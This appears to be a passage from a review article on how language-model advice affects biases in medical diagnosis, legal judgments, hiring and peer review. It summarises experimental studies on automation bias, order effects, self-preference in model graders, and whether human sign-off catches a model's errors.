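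*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an editorial by Rodman and Zwaan that objects to this whole line of testing. They argue that a case designed to induce an error shows that the error is possible, not that it is common in a clinic. They would rather test the doctor and the model together, because the two may err in different ways. For example, a model might supply the base rate for a disease, while the doctor adjusts it for the patient's circumstances.

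### Debiasing in diagnosis without AI

Teaching doctors about bias has had mixed results. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies with 1,530 participants. Eight studies reported that at least one method improved diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four measured other outcomes, such as knowledge of biases.

The methods were lessons about biases, lessons in strategies for avoiding them, and tools such as checklists. Each succeeded in more than half of the studies that used it, and no method clearly did best. Five of the seven studies that the reviewers rated good found a benefit, compared with one of the four they rated poor. These counts do not show how large the benefits were.

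More than half of the participants were medical students, and only 30 were fully qualified senior doctors. No study examined diagnoses in a real clinical setting or followed people over the long term. As with the training of risk analysts described earlier, it is unclear whether the benefit extends beyond the classroom.

Rodman and Zwaan suggest that the results are mixed partly because apparent biases in diagnosis often reflect gaps in knowledge. A doctor who settles too early on a familiar disease may not know which symptoms distinguish it from a rarer one. One method in Tung and Melchiorre's review taught doctors the features that separate similar diseases. If missing knowledge is the main problem, a language model should help more than a lecture on bias, because it can supply the facts a doctor lacks in a particular case.

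### How doctors respond to correct and faulty advice

A model's knowledge helps doctors only if they accept it. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unaided doctors. If the 2-point gain came from moving towards the model's answers, the doctors gave those answers a weight of only about 0.13, a third of the average weight people give to advice.

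That looks like too little trust, but other trials found too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases after a 20-hour course on using AI, which included practice in evaluating its output. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

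| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the second difference implies a loss of about 37 points on the cases with faulty advice. The course evidently did not prevent automation bias. However, every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so we cannot tell how much worse the faulty advice was than no advice, or how much worse doctors would have done without the course.

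Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
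|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These suggestions were about images and did not come from a language model. Few hospitals would also keep a system that failed on 30% of its cases. If a system made one error in 200 cases, a radiologist might be better at spotting it because it stands out, or worse because 199 correct suggestions have made checking seem pointless.

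Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested advice with natural errors. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

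These doctors switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Calling this automation bias would be too strong, because a doctor who accepted every answer from the model would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Other studies have found different levels of trust among clinicians. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. Specialists judging images in their own field have more to check a suggestion against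 than nurses judging short written cases.

### How the presentation of advice affects doctors

Sources make an answer easier to check, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each cited source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched | 77% | 34% |
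| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept own answer | 35% | 92% |

The lower row rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive sources at random, so the causation may be reversed, with doctors reading the sources more generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The pattern is still worrying, because careful users are supposed to check the sources. Checking usually helped these doctors, except when a wrong answer looked well supported. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 66% of the rest.

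The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans.

| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no model | Matched the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
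|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the last improvement was statistically significant. Doctors who saw the ranked list agreed most often with a wrong first suggestion, even though listing several possible diagnoses is a standard remedy for anchoring and for settling on an answer too soon. As with considering the opposite, reading a finished list may help less than thinking of the alternatives oneself.

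Differences in GPT-4's own answers may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Its accuracy ranged from 65% for the first item on the list to 80% with written reasoning, and it made different mistakes in each format. Radiologists might have made some of those mistakes anyway. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, the advantage of written reasoning was no longer significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from a biased system.

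A model's wording could bias a doctor even when every fact is correct. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, while an average of 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong.

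In 19 of those harmful changes, the model's own answer was correct. One participant correctly answered that earwax needed no treatment in a patient who heard well, then changed the answer after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. This resembles loss aversion, but it could equally be a misreading. No group read the same facts in neutral wording, so the experiment with people cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the content.

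To test whether wording alone misleads people, researchers had several models write up the same set of claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 then read each version twice, once instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and once to show human biases. The two simulated readers chose different answers 1.1% of the time with GPT-5.1's text, and up to 16% of the time with text from small models. But the Bayesian reader's accuracy also varied, from 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's text to 75% with the worst small model's. If all the texts had conveyed the information equally well, its accuracy should have been about the same with each. The small models probably garbled some facts, so the simulation offers little evidence that wording alone misleads people, and even less that strong models' wording does.

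Evidence from clinics is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the result would be the same if they had ignored the chatbot, so the trial does not show that they would have caught a biased assessment.

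### The order of evidence in court

A court should reach the same verdict whether it hears the evidence against a defendant first or last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, on average, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with those from an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

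The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

| | Rated once, at the end | Also rated halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People and models gave more weight to what they read last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the small shift that dice caused in Jev's sentencing recommendations. Rating the case halfway through the evidence increased the effect in all three. This suggests that people using think-first designs should see all the evidence before they record a judgment.

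Bessis and colleagues then tried three other prompts. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth. Telling it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its answer had no reliable effect. For GPT-5.2, neither the expert prompt nor the careful one helped, and telling it to be ready to justify its answer raised the order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The test did not allow the models to write out their reasoning, so a longer analysis might have reduced the effect more.

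Software could deal with this bias more simply by giving the model the evidence in both orders and averaging the two ratings. The average would be the same whichever passage the court heard first, but the judge would still have heard the evidence in only one order.

None of the people in this comparison used a model. Under the formula for advice, a person with the average order effect of about 1.3 who gave GPT-5.2's advice a weight of 0.39 would have an effect of about 0.95. With GPT-4o's advice, the effect would rise slightly, to about 1.4. These are only predictions, and they assume that judges would treat a model like any other adviser.

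A model may resist some biases that affect judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with American federal judges. The judges had been swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o followed precedent. An adviser is most useful when its errors differ from the judge's, but Posner and Saran did not show GPT-4o's opinions to judges.

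The closest field evidence concerns risk scores, a simpler tool than a language model. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a Wisconsin judge received risk scores for some arrested people but not for others. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The trial covered only one judge, and it measured whether decisions were correct rather than testing for any specific bias.

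### Biased recommendations in hiring

The main concern in hiring is social bias, or treating people differently because of the group they belong to. Preferring a white applicant to an equally qualified Black one violates a standard of fair treatment rather than the standards of good estimation that a cognitive bias like anchoring violates. Both kinds of bias can affect the same decision, as when an employer accepts a model's socially biased recommendation because of automation bias.

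Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose among applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers matched the applicants' qualifications and signalled race through names and organisation memberships. Some choices came with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This bias was imported from the AI rather than amplified by it, since people had shown no preference on their own. They followed the AI whether it favoured white applicants or applicants of other races, and were sometimes influenced even when they considered its recommendations poor or unimportant.

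Matching the applicants' qualifications made the experiment fair but also made it easier to follow the AI. Someone choosing between two equally good applicants loses nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, but might resist it if the favoured applicant were clearly worse. Participants may have chosen at equal rates without AI partly because they knew researchers were watching. Real employers often discriminate, and a neutral model could help them discriminate less.

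In the Washington experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Committing to criteria before seeing any applicants may be a stronger protection, because it gives the employer something to check a recommendation against. This removed gender bias in the experiment described earlier, but it was not tested in the Washington experiment.

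### Models as reviewers and graders

Editors and funders have to rank work whose value may not be clear for years, so reviewers' biases are hard to correct afterwards. Bias toward prestigious authors is well documented. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the same finance paper to many reviewers. Of those who saw only a little-known author's name on it, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's.

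Models show a similar preference. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, collected about 27,000 evaluations of economics papers from a language model, varying the supposed authors. The model distinguished strong papers from weak ones, but it also favoured famous economists, leading institutions and men. An author's record carries some information about quality, as the base-rate argument would suggest. But a journal that wants to judge the paper alone can remove the names before a model reads it, which is easier than getting a human reviewer to disregard names they already know.

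The order in which a grader reads two answers should not matter either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Lianmin Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this, had models compare pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude in only 24%. Using similar answers makes the bias look larger, because even a slight preference for one position can change the verdict. As with evidence in court, a grader can compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

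Self-preference is harder to remove. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people, even when human judges thought them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it. Researchers might therefore gain an unearned advantage if they polish a paper with the same model that later reviews it. Using a different model for the review would help only if that model did not also favour the first model's style.

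These biases would matter less if models were excellent at judging research, but the evidence that they are is mixed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and checked their choices against experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

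With 92 pairs, coin tosses would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result in the original test is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals. The labels are also expert opinions rather than research results. Still, models' general ability has clearly not made them good judges of research. Specialized training may help more, since the pair of models described earlier, which were trained on past decisions about management research, beat a majority of experts.

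A model can help reviewers without ranking anything. At a large machine-learning conference in 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, in which a model commented on reviews that were vague, mistaken or unprofessional. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The model had the checking role, commenting after reviewers had reached their own verdicts. The trial measured review quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers became less impressed by famous names.

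### Whether human sign-off catches a model's bias

Organisations often respond to concerns about biased models by promising that a person will make the final decision. The medical experiments provide a rough test of whether that safeguard works.

| Reviewers | How often they withstood wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Dermatology doctors who had first answered correctly | 65% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms, by experience | 20% to 46% |
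| Radiologists who saw one suggested diagnosis | 69% to 75% |
| Radiologists who saw a ranked list | 20% to 37% |
| Mostly nurses, short written cases | 50% |

The studies used different measures, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In all of them, though, qualified people failed to catch a substantial share of the wrong advice, and in some they missed most of it.

Human sign-off can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Based on Chanda and colleagues' figures, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors, who had the final say, were right in 82.6%. They were right in 31 of the 92 decisions the model got wrong, but wrong in 67 that it got right. At those rates, giving doctors the final say improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time.

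That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. The questions came from public exam collections that it may have seen in training, and a doctor with a real patient can notice things that no exam question mentions. But the general pattern is common. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, however, they did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone, especially on decision-making tasks.

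A bias is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because a single recommendation seldom reveals it. A wrong diagnosis may conflict with a scan, but an employer has no reason to object when a model recommends interviewing one of two equally good applicants. If the model recommended the white applicant in 90 of 100 such pairs, the employer would have to compare many recommendations to notice.

Organisations also cannot count on reviewers to learn from results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of invented patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive. The physicians saw the outcome of each treatment but still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

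Supporters of sign-off can point out that, even when it doesn't catch errors, it makes someone answerable for the decision and gives a patient or defendant a person to appeal to. Sign-off may also work better when the reviewer judges the case before seeing the model's answer, although the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

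An organisation that relies on reviewers to sign off on recommendations can measure how well they catch errors. It can mix a few recommendations it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, count how many they reject, and stop the rest before they affect anyone. Reviewers who know that errors have been planted will probably check more carefully than usual, which would make the count too favourable but might also improve the reviews.
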